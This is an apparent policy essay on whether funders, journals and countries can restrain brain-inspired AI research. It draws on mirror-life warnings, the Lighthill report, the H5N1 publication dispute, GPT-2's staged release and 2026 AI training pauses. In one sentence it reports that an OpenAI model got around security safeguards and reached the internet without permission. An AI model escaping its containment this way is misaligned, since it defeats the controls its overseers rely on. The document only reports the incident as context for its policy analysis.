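Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, with right-handed DNA and mostly left-handed amino acids. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and a bacterium built entirely from them would be a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it.

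In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in the journal Science that mirror bacteria could cause severe harm to people, animals and plants. They estimated that nobody could make one for at least a decade, according to TSL, a British plant science laboratory. Common Dreams quotes their conclusion that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence shows that they wouldn't be extraordinarily dangerous. The scientists asked funders not to support attempts to create them. The group included several scientists who had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, according to JCVI, a genomics institute.

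Others had warned about mirror life long before 2024. *Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025) cites a 1992 letter in Science warning that mirror life would be immune to attack by ordinary life, and a similar 2010 warning in WIRED. Yet the European Union, the United States and China all funded projects related to mirror life, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. The 2024 warning was different because it came with a detailed technical report, and because some of its authors were giving up a goal of their own.

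Funders responded quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, or that the synthetic biology they support should avoid it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium in 2025. Scientists discussed the subject that year at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester, and the National Academies in Washington held a workshop and published the proceedings in 2026. The American policy of July 2026 classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which rules out federal money for it. No government had passed a law against creating mirror organisms by September 2026.

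Some scientists think a ban is premature. An immunologist told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the report should have included more on how the immune system might respond and which drugs might work. But the disagreement is mostly about how certain the danger is and when to act, and hardly anyone argues that the world needs mirror bacteria.

The effort to prevent mirror bacteria is the closest precedent for restraining brain-inspired AI, because the scientists involved want to stop something that nobody can make yet. To spare useful research, JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria* recommends that work on individual mirror molecules continue, since they could serve as long-lasting drugs and don't directly lead to a living cell. The equivalent for the cortex team would be to keep recording from animals but agree never to train a general AI with any learning rule it found.

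That line would be far less safe for AI. Getting from a mirror protein to a mirror bacterium would probably take ten to thirty years of difficult laboratory work, during which other people could notice and object. Byrnes thinks a small team could get from a promising learning algorithm to superintelligence in two years or less. Even in mirror biology, scientists are unsure how early to stop. Late in 2025 the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which now coordinates the discussion, warned that neighboring research might make mirror life possible by accident. Slides from a presentation earlier that year, which the National Academies put online, suggest preventing anyone from assembling a whole mirror genome and monitoring who buys mirror-image DNA, but an algorithm has no special ingredient that a supplier could monitor.

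The incentives differ even more. The scientists who issued the 2024 call could think of no beneficial use for mirror bacteria, and nobody is known to be trying to make them, so funders gave up almost nothing. Investors put $500 million into Flourish because they expect the brain's algorithm to be enormously useful. Funders also can't learn much yet from the apparent success of the mirror life call, because by the scientists' own estimate, no one could have made a mirror bacterium before the mid-2030s even without it.

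### The Lighthill report

Britain once cut public funding for AI itself, though nobody involved thought AI was too dangerous. In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main public funder of AI research at British universities, asked James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician and expert on fluids, was an outsider to AI. His survey appeared in 1973.

Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. The first was industrial and military automation, and the second was computer modeling of the brain and behavior. He thought both were worthwhile, although he expected the first to draw closer to engineering and the second to neuroscience. The third, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two by producing machines with general abilities. Lighthill considered it a failure. Its programs worked on small artificial problems but not on realistic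 ones, because the number of possibilities to check grew too quickly.

AI researchers disputed this, and Donald Michie of Edinburgh and John McCarthy of Stanford debated Lighthill on television. The council nevertheless withdrew most of its support for general AI. Edinburgh, the largest British center, lost much of its robotics program, and serious work continued at only a few universities. Companies had little interest in paying for AI research. American defense agencies also reduced their spending on AI in the mid-1970s, so some of the decline might have happened without Lighthill's report.

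Britain restored the funding in 1983, roughly a decade after cutting it, because it feared a foreign competitor, not because of the scientific argument. Japan had announced a large program to build intelligent computers, and Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million over five years.

Some researchers left Britain during that decade. Geoffrey Hinton finished his doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978, had trouble finding money for neural networks in Britain, and moved to California. There he worked with David Rumelhart, and the two later showed what backpropagation could do. It isn't possible to tell how much the Lighthill report contributed to Hinton's difficulty, since it had favored models of the brain. But if the cut delayed AI in Britain, it doesn't seem to have delayed this discovery elsewhere.

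Governments can withhold public money from a field for ten years when they think it doesn't work. A funder who wants to restrain brain-inspired AI worries instead that it might work. The British council could assume that few others would be eager to continue research it considered a failure. But if a foundation refuses to fund the cortex team because the project might succeed, it should expect others to see the same potential and offer the team money.

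### Comparing the cases

The table scores each case on four features that seemed likely to help restraint. A score of 2 means the feature clearly helped, 1 means it was mixed, and 0 means it was missing. For Lighthill, "visible harm" means visible failure, since that was the reason for the cut. The last column gives the fifth feature, duration.

| Case | Clear boundary | Few private substitutes | Scientists agree | Visible harm | Total | Duration |
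|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells, 2001 limit | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7½ years |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 pause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 years |
| Mirror life, 2024 call | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 years so far |
| Lighthill cuts | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | About 10 years |
| Brain-inspired AI research | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 to 25 years needed |

Brain-inspired AI gets its single point because a funder can recognize a project that builds a working model to improve AI, even though the animal experiments behind such models are hard to classify. It gets no point for substitutes, because three start-ups raised $705 million in half a year. Scientists also don't agree that there is a problem. Zador and colleagues ask for more money in their roadmap and treat efficient training as a goal. No brain-inspired algorithm has yet caused the kind of harm that worries Byrnes. The duration is Byrnes's 2025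 guess of how long the discovery might take. A funder who wanted to cover all of it would need a policy that outlasted several presidents.

The limit on stem cell funding was clear, which made it easy to obey but also easy to get around, because scientists knew which work needed other money. The gain-of-function rules were vague enough that scientists couldn't be sure what was allowed, so the rules may have discouraged harmless research as well. A funder of brain research would have to choose between a clear limit and a vague one. A clear limit would do less damage to medicine, but it would also stop less of the dangerous work.

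The totals are poor predictors of how long a restriction lasts. The stem cell limit lasted more than twice as long as the gain-of-function pause, though both have the same total. An election did more to end the stem cell limit than any of the four features, and rivalry with Japan ended the British cuts. With only four cases and this many possible causes, one can easily invent an explanation that fits them all. The scores may also be biased, because whoever assigns them knows how each case turned out.

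The choice of cases is also a problem, because people remember the disputes that made the news and tend to miss funders who quietly stopped supporting a line of research, whether or not that stopped the research. The cases make restraint look too difficult if quiet refusals usually work, and too easy if most of them fail at once because somebody else pays. Three of the four cases also concern biology, where researchers need embryos, secure laboratories or unusual chemicals. AI researchers in Lighthill's time needed scarce computers, but a person with a new learning rule can now test a small model on one rented chip.

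Economists could get better evidence from neuroscience itself by applying Furman and colleagues' method to the BRAIN Initiative's 2024 budget cut, which closed its program on targeted brain circuits to new applications for reasons unrelated to AI. They could count the new American and foreign papers that cite the main papers the program had built on, and compare the counts with those for a similar field that kept its funding. The stem cell shortfall was largest in 2003, two years after the policy began, so an effect of the 2024 cut might be visible in papers from 2026. If start-ups and foreign laboratories had made up the shortfall by then, the foundation would know roughly how much time it could gain by refusing the cortex team.

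## Evidence from journals, conferences and researchers who withheld results

Suppose the foundation funds the cortex team after all, and four years later the team has a learning rule that works on a computer. The foundation can no longer refuse the money, but the team, a journal or a conference could still decide not to publish the rule. Biologists have long faced such decisions, because some of their papers explain how to make a germ more dangerous.

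### How a journal screens a dual-use paper

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) screens every manuscript sent to its 16 journals. Gordon, Casini and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Biorisk Management Case Study*:

1. Software searches the manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of germs and toxins on a US government list.
2. A person goes through it with a set of questions about how somebody could misuse the work.
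3. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief reviews the paper.
4. The editor may also consult a committee that includes current and former members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government.
5. The journal decides whether to publish. As of 2023, ASM had never rejected a paper or cut details from one over dual-use concerns, though it had published some with an accompanying editorial.

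Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors order a separate peer review of the risk of misuse and reject a paper if the risk outweighs the benefit. They may also remove a paper they have already published, although removal does little once readers have copies.

### The bird flu papers

The best-known attempt to hold back details began in 2011, when two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin sent his to Nature. The dispute over these papers later helped lead to the pause in gain-of-function funding.

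NSABB recommended that the journals publish the general conclusion that H5N1 could become transmissible among mammals, but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the US government agreed, passed on the advice as a non-binding request, and began work on a secure way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* calls the board's recommendation unprecedented.

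The secure channel for sharing the full papers was the weak point. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that American policy since 1985 has allowed only open publication or classification. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that nobody had the authority to decide who could see the full papers, since one laboratory was Dutch and one journal was international.

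The board met again in March 2012 to review revised manuscripts and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne, so the papers would not immediately enable someone to make a weapon. Knowledge of the mutations might help health officials watch for them in nature, and keeping it from other countries could damage cooperation against pandemics. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse in the near term and doubted that officials could use the mutation data soon.

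NIH's director and the US health secretary accepted the new advice in April, The Scientist reported. Dutch officials still insisted that Fouchier needed an export permit to publish, and he at first refused to apply for one, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. He later applied for the permit and received it. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, about four and a half months after the US government announced its request, and Science published Fouchier's in June, about six months after the announcement. Both papers included their methods.

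The board's original compromise made sense for bird flu, because a health official can use the warning that H5N1 might become airborne without knowing how to make it airborne. It would work badly for the cortex team, because readers of its paper would want the learning rule itself. If the paper announced an efficient rule but left it out, rivals would mainly learn that one exists.

### How often journals step in

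Disputes like this are very rare. Rappert (2014) collected the available figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM's journals after 2003, three went to extra biosecurity review, about one in 5,300. The Nature Publishing Group identified dual-use potential in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* notes that editors and advisers also decided in favor of publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and the synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox.

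In a survey described in *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of 155 life science journals had a written dual-use policy. One editor seemed to think that such a policy would require two different methods of peer review. Such policies have since become more common in biology, but only about a fifth of leading AI journals have one.

The low counts could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that reviewers miss them. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence by screening 52,713 biology preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. A keyword search picked out 2,361. A language model then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches and flagged 232. If it flagged the same share of all 2,361, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged, some 27 times the rate at the Nature journals. But the study and the journals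 used different criteria, no experts checked the flags on a large scale, and the model's scores varied too much between runs to support firm conclusions.

Rappert gives several reasons why reviewers find so little. Each paper usually adds only a little to what scientists already know, so it is hard to single out one as the dangerous step. Reviewers also take the benefits of research for granted but want proof of the risks, and they know little about who might misuse the research. He suggests judging whole lines of research instead, which would return the decision to funders.

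Individual scientists may hold back more than the journals' records show. In a 2007 survey of American life scientists, nearly one in six respondents had changed a project, their choice of collaborators or what they communicated because they worried about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those contacted completed the survey, and the people most concerned about the subject were probably more likely to respond.

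### Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a statement of "broader impact" in every paper in 2020. That year it received about 9,500 submissions, sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021 the organizers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that includes whether the paper discusses possible negative effects on society. They also recruited many more ethics reviewers, who examined more than 200 papers.

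*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analyzed a sample of the 2020 statements. They covered bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other subjects, and varied greatly in how specific they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. Both studies looked at published papers, so neither could show whether writing a statement had persuaded anyone to withhold a method.

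Under these rules, the cortex team could honestly say that its algorithm would help the environment by saving electricity and would let poorer universities afford AI research. An ethics reviewer looking for biased data or privacy violations would have no reason to object.

### GPT-2 and secrecy at AI companies

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

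By then two young researchers from Brown University had trained and released their own copy of the full model, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They could do this because OpenAI had described the method, though it withheld the finished model and its training data. The nine-month delay therefore mostly affected people who couldn't afford to train a copy. Staged release also depends on having weaker versions to release first, and a learning rule has none, because anyone who can run it on a small model can try it on a large one.

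AI companies have since begun to withhold methods too, largely for commercial reasons. OpenAI left the model's size, design and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher there could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. DeepMind said its policies still allowed teams to publish and contribute to wider research.

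If a company like Flourish finds the brain's algorithm, it will probably keep the algorithm secret to protect its investment, so no journal editor will see it. Secrecy would slow the algorithm's spread, which matters if Byrnes is right that tens of thousands of actors could otherwise use it. But the company could still train a powerful AI on a few chips, and the public would be less likely to learn about it beforehand than if a journal had published the method.

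### The withheld cryptography results

The most recent example of AI developers withholding a dangerous discovery became public on December 5, 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

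The weaknesses don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. The secret therefore has to last only until enough of the internet has switched. Rappert describes a similar case from 2013, when researchers found what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence until there was an antitoxin. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

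Engineers couldn't deploy a replacement standard against a learning algorithm, because the algorithm isn't a flaw in an existing system. The nearest equivalent would be a reliable way to align brain-like AGI, and nobody knows when that will exist. The algorithm might have to stay secret for decades, and the two separate discoveries in cryptography suggest that it wouldn't. If five other groups each had an independent 20% chance per year of finding it, the chance that none of them did would be 33% after one year (0.8^5) and about 1% after four.

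The two companies also had a good reason to speak publicly, since a warning encourages people to switch. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. A public warning about a learning algorithm would cause similar alarm and alert rivals that the search was worth funding, but it would give most people nothing they could act on.

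The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in their statement, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The argument is persuasive for cryptography, because defenders who find a weakness early can replace the system. It is weaker for a learning algorithm, because finding one first would let safety researchers begin to study it but wouldn't give them a defense.

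### Preprints, scaling and publicity

Even an editor who caught every dangerous paper would usually be too late, because machine learning researchers often post a preprint before or soon after they submit a paper. The preprint server arXiv received more than 42,000 submissions in October 2026, and screening them for fifteen minutes each would take about 65 specialists working full time. Language models could do the first pass, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, but existing screens are designed to detect other risks. As a check on their method, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 random arXiv papers for biological dual-use risks. The average was 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 5, and a paper on a learning algorithm would presumably score about the same.

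Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors declare dual-use content when they post a preprint, and that journals keep abstracts open but give detailed methods only to approved researchers. Restricting access to methods suits a long laboratory protocol better than an algorithm, which an approved researcher could email to others. Publishers who met in September 2025 worried about authors publishing by another route, according to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*.

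Reviewers may also fail to recognize a dangerous algorithm, because its advantage might appear only in large training runs. They would more often mistake a harmless algorithm for a dangerous one, since many methods that look impressive in small models stop helping in larger ones. A conference that held up every paper reporting a tenfold gain in efficiency would mostly delay ordinary research.

Flagging a paper also draws attention to it. A normal submission goes to several reviewers, and the people best able to judge a learning algorithm often work for companies that would profit from it. If an editor asks for a special security review, these reviewers learn that somebody considers the method unusually powerful. Rejecting the paper may not keep it out of print. Science Editor describes a discussion in which journal editors couldn't agree on a rule for whether to warn another journal about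 a paper they had rejected over dual-use concerns.

### What NeuroAI researchers expect of one another

Many of these problems would be smaller if researchers consulted someone before posting a result. The botulinum researchers, for example, asked several US agencies whether to publish the sequence. Their field had well-known rules about dangerous germs, whereas NeuroAI has no comparable rules about efficient algorithms.

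The workshop that led to the 2026 roadmap also produced a longer report, by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues. Most of the threats it lists concern money, training and competition with industry for staff. The report mentions misuse of AI only in connection with misinformation, privacy and security. Students and postdocs separately listed weaknesses, including poor education in ethics and safety, and a lack of credit for safety work in grant and hiring decisions. One participant, the roboticist Chiara Bartolozzi, hoped that AI based on bodies and actions would need less data and computation, so that independent researchers could afford it, which she called "more democratic and freer".

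In the roadmap, Zador and colleagues recommend that training programs teach AI ethics and that researchers talk to policymakers early. But both the roadmap and the longer report present efficient training only as a goal. A student who found an efficient algorithm would learn from both documents to see it as a success, and would need to publish it to get a job.

Ethics bodies have concentrated on other dangers. UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology deals mainly with devices that read or change brain activity, and with people's privacy and consent. A 2018 opinion on dual use from the Human Brain Project, a large European program that also built brain-inspired computers, was about political, security, intelligence and military uses. The closest thing to a relevant norm is Mineault and colleagues' preference for methods that add more safety than capability.

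### Reviewing the cortex team's paper

A better review would start with questions about learning algorithms. Suppose the cortex team reports a rule that it found in mice and then used to train three small language models. With 6 × 10^15 FLOP, the rule matched an ordinary model trained with 2.5 times as much computation. With ten times more computation the saving was 5-fold, and with a hundred times more it was 10-fold. The editor begins with four trigger questions:

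| Trigger question | Answer for this paper |
|---|---|
| Could a reader run the method on a computer? | Yes, with about a page of code |
| Does it save at least fivefold in data or computation compared with the best public method? | Yes, tenfold in computation |
| Does the saving grow in larger training runs? | Yes, in three small tests |
| Does it work on ordinary chips? | Yes |

A paper that receives four positive answers goes to a confidential review by two specialists with no stake in an AI company. They first extrapolate the trend in the saving. If the saving keeps doubling with each tenfold increase in computation, a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would have a 640-fold saving and match an ordinary run of about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the American threshold. About 170 H100s could complete the smaller run in 100 days. If the saving stays at tenfold, the same run would match an ordinary run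 of only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

The reviewers could test which trend is right by training a model with 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which would take one H100 about 42 hours. The first trend predicts a 40-fold saving and the second a 10-fold one. If they measured a 25-fold saving, it would still be growing, but more slowly, and at that new pace the large run would match about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. A test a hundred times larger would be more informative, but it would need a hundred H100s for 42 hours, and more people would learn what the reviewers were testing. Each further test would also bring them closer to training the kind of AI they are worried about.

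They could then recommend one of four outcomes:

- **Publish everything.** This would be right if the saving had leveled off at tenfold, but it hasn't.
- **Publish the mouse experiments without the rule or the code.** Neuroscientists would get part of the benefit. But other scientists might reconstruct the rule from the recordings, as Wu and Maass built a simple rule from other researchers' findings.
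- **Delay the paper for six months and brief a government safety team.** The team would keep its claim to the discovery, and officials would have some time to prepare.
- **Reject it.** The authors could submit it to another conference the next day.

The delay seems the best choice for a result this uncertain. In the worked example of costs and benefits, delaying the dangerous algorithm by a year was worth $100 billion. If only one in a thousand papers that reached this stage contained such an algorithm, and no one else was about to find it, a six-month delay would be worth an average of $50 million per paper. Holding up an ordinary machine learning paper for six months would rarely cost nearly that much.

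But the delay would achieve nothing if the team had already posted a preprint, and it could do harm if a reviewer told a competitor. Byrnes's doubts about regulating researchers who work with small models apply here too, because a conference can't delay a paper that nobody submits, so the review would have to start in the laboratory. NSABB similarly said in 2012 that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in a project, well before there is a manuscript. ASM, a large publisher, also wants institutions to flag risky research long before publication.

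The foundation could arrange this for the cortex team by making the grant conditional on confidential review before any preprint. It would have no such influence if it refused to fund a team and the team raised the money from investors instead.

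## Evidence on unilateral restraint and displacement to other countries

If the foundation turns the cortex team down, a laboratory in Shanghai or Heidelberg could run the same experiments. If a whole country stopped this research, the same displacement would occur on a larger scale.

### A formula for displacement

Suppose a country supplies a share s of the world's relevant research and halts all of it, and others replace a fraction r of what it gave up. World effort then falls by

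s × (1 − r)

With s = 0.4 and r = 0.5, effort falls by 20%. If progress is proportional to effort, a discovery that was ten years away now takes 10 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5 years. With s = 0.1 and the same r, effort falls by 5% and the discovery takes about 10.5 years.

The fraction r can be greater than 1 or less than 0. If restraint draws in more money than it removes, as the American limit on stem cell funding probably did, r is above 1 and the discovery comes sooner. If other countries follow the example, r is negative. Suppose a country with 40% of the world's research stops, and other countries respond by cutting half that amount, another 20% of the world total. World effort falls by 60%, and the discovery takes 25 years. People who disagree about unilateral restraint often disagree about the sign of r, because some expect restraint to provoke rivals and others expect it to persuade them.

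Progress may not be proportional to effort. When several laboratories are chasing the same result, losing one of them causes little delay. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, the 20% cut would stretch ten years to 11.2 instead of 12.5. Growth in effort also shortens the delay. If world effort were rising by 20% a year, the cut would delay the result by about one year, because the remaining researchers would soon be doing more than everyone does now. The formula underestimates the delay if the country that stops has something nobody else can supply, such as the only microscopes fast enough to map a cortex.

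The discovery might also depend on a lucky idea that could come in any year, in which case ten years would be only an average. The chance of a discovery within five years would then be 39% at full effort and 33% after a 20% cut.

### Brain programs outside the United States

The China Brain Project is the most relevant, because it has treated AI as part of brain science from the start. Chinese planners describe it as "one body, two wings", where the body is basic research on cognition and the wings are brain disease and brain-inspired computing. The government made it a national priority in 2016 and began large-scale funding in 2021, with about 5 billion yuan (roughly $700 million) expected over five years.

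Much of the resulting engineering reduces power use rather than the number of operations. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a computer with 960 neuromorphic chips that simulates more than two billion neurons on about 2,000 watts. A month later the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation released SpikingBrain, a pair of language models whose artificial neurons are inactive most of the time. Its researchers reported needing less than 2% of the usual training data, but they started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, so the result is not evidence of a more efficient way to learn from scratch.

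The European Union has become a smaller funder. Its Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in 2023. The main successor, EBRAINS, is a shared collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software that received €38 million for 2024 to 2026. Manchester and Heidelberg still have the neuromorphic computers that the Human Brain Project paid for. Japan's program, Brain/MINDS, began in 2014 by mapping the marmoset brain. Its second phase started in 2024 and combines digital models of the brain with research on dementia and mental illness.

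These budgets allow a very rough estimate of s. If a third of China's money goes to brain-inspired research, China spends about $50 million a year on it. Adding $15 million for Europe and a guess of $10 million for Japan gives $75 million. The earlier estimate for American public and private spending on relevant work was $280 million, so the world total would be about $355 million. The table shows how long a discovery otherwise ten years away would take under three kinds of American restraint.

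| What stops | Share of world spending (s) | Nothing replaced | Half replaced | Nine-tenths replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants under a narrow public rule | 7% | 10.8 years | 10.4 years | 10.1 years |
| Grants under a broad public rule | 34% | 15.1 years | 12.0 years | 10.3 years |
| All public and private work | 79% | 47 years | 16.5 years | 10.9 years |

No funder could impose the restraint in the last row, because it would take a law that also bound companies. The American shares are probably too high, because the estimate leaves out Chinese companies and a dollar pays for more research in China. Researchers appear to be more evenly divided between the two countries. Based on papers at the NeurIPS conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that 42% of the top fifth of AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China. In 2019 the figures were 59% and 11%.

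MacroPolo also found that 47% of these researchers had earned their first degree in China, more than in any other country. An American ban could therefore raise r by sending some of them home with their skills. For the narrow rule, which does the least harm to medicine, the choice of r makes little difference because the delay is at most ten months, and about five if others replace half the work.

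### The most optimistic laboratory decides

The formula treats research as a quantity that each country produces, but a single laboratory can give everyone an algorithm by publishing it. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups can each take an action alone, the group with the most favorable opinion of it decides for all of them.

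Suppose five laboratories have independently found the cortex's learning rule, and each estimates the net benefit of publishing it. Their estimates are −8, −6, −5, −3 and +1. The average is −4.2 and four of the five would keep the rule secret, but the fifth publishes it because its own estimate is positive.

The chance that at least one laboratory publishes harmful research rises quickly with the number of laboratories, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. If publishing is harmful and each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise, the chance that at least one of five laboratories publishes is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With twenty laboratories, it is 97%.

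Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which each group gives weight to what the others would do, for example by publishing only if a majority agrees. Among five laboratories with independent errors, a majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. In brain research the errors wouldn't be independent, because researchers who learned from the same roadmap could all make the same mistake, and a vote would confirm it. The laboratories would also have to know about one another, and a group that has told nobody about its discovery can't be consulted.

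Physicists faced this problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their measurements of nuclear fission. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results, and the others then published theirs.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to people who can block something. If any one of ten funders could veto the cortex project, the most fearful of them would decide whether it went ahead. A foundation that declines an application can't block the project, because the team can apply to another funder.

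### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

AI companies provided some evidence about unilateral restraint in late 2026, though it concerns language models. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz,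 2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Pretraining stops for about 42 days, but Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods during the pause. In terms of the formula, work inside the same company replaces about 94% of what the pause removes, before any competitor reacts.

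A restriction that applies to every new model delays progress more. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei has proposed that legislators require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each late model delays its successors. It is still modest because researchers continue working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

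All these figures come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, and the model's makers favor a much longer slowdown. The statistician Olle Häggström raises an objection that doesn't depend on the model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If Anthropic trained six more generations before AI reached a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would total twelve weeks.

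Refusing to fund one part of brain research probably has the same weakness as the pretraining delay. If the foundation stopped paying for the cortex team's computer model, the team could analyze recordings and read other people's papers in the meantime, then build the model faster when money arrived.

### Who takes over the work

The formula counts replacement as neutral, but a funder also has to consider who the replacement would be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post put numbers on a similar argument. If a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% when it leads and 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. Suppose a year's delay would raise both chances by two percentage points. A 10% risk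 of losing the lead would lower the expected chance of a good outcome by 10% of the 20-point gap, which is also two points, and so cancel the gain.

Lifland instead concludes from the same rivalry that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so neither country can gain enough time by itself. He is betting that r is negative. If the negotiations failed, he would have the United States resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing.

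*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI company employees with 1,386 signatures, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, reports that the signatories include cofounders or chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and reads the statement as a plea to solve a collective action problem. Shengjia Zhao, who signed it, added that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

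The reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) supports restraint on brain research less than it might seem to. Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give safety researchers plenty to study, so extra time is now worth more. Brain-like AGI is still at the earlier stage, since no working system exists to examine. If Amodei is right, a year's delay before an efficient learning algorithm is discovered is worth less than a year's delay just after. Byrnes would answer that there may not be a full year available after the discovery.

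### Signals from China

On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and prohibited exports, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft covers some overseas deployment of restricted models, but not access through apps or websites, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua reports that one aim is to keep AI under human control, and that the outright prohibitions would include using AI to write and mutate malicious code. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

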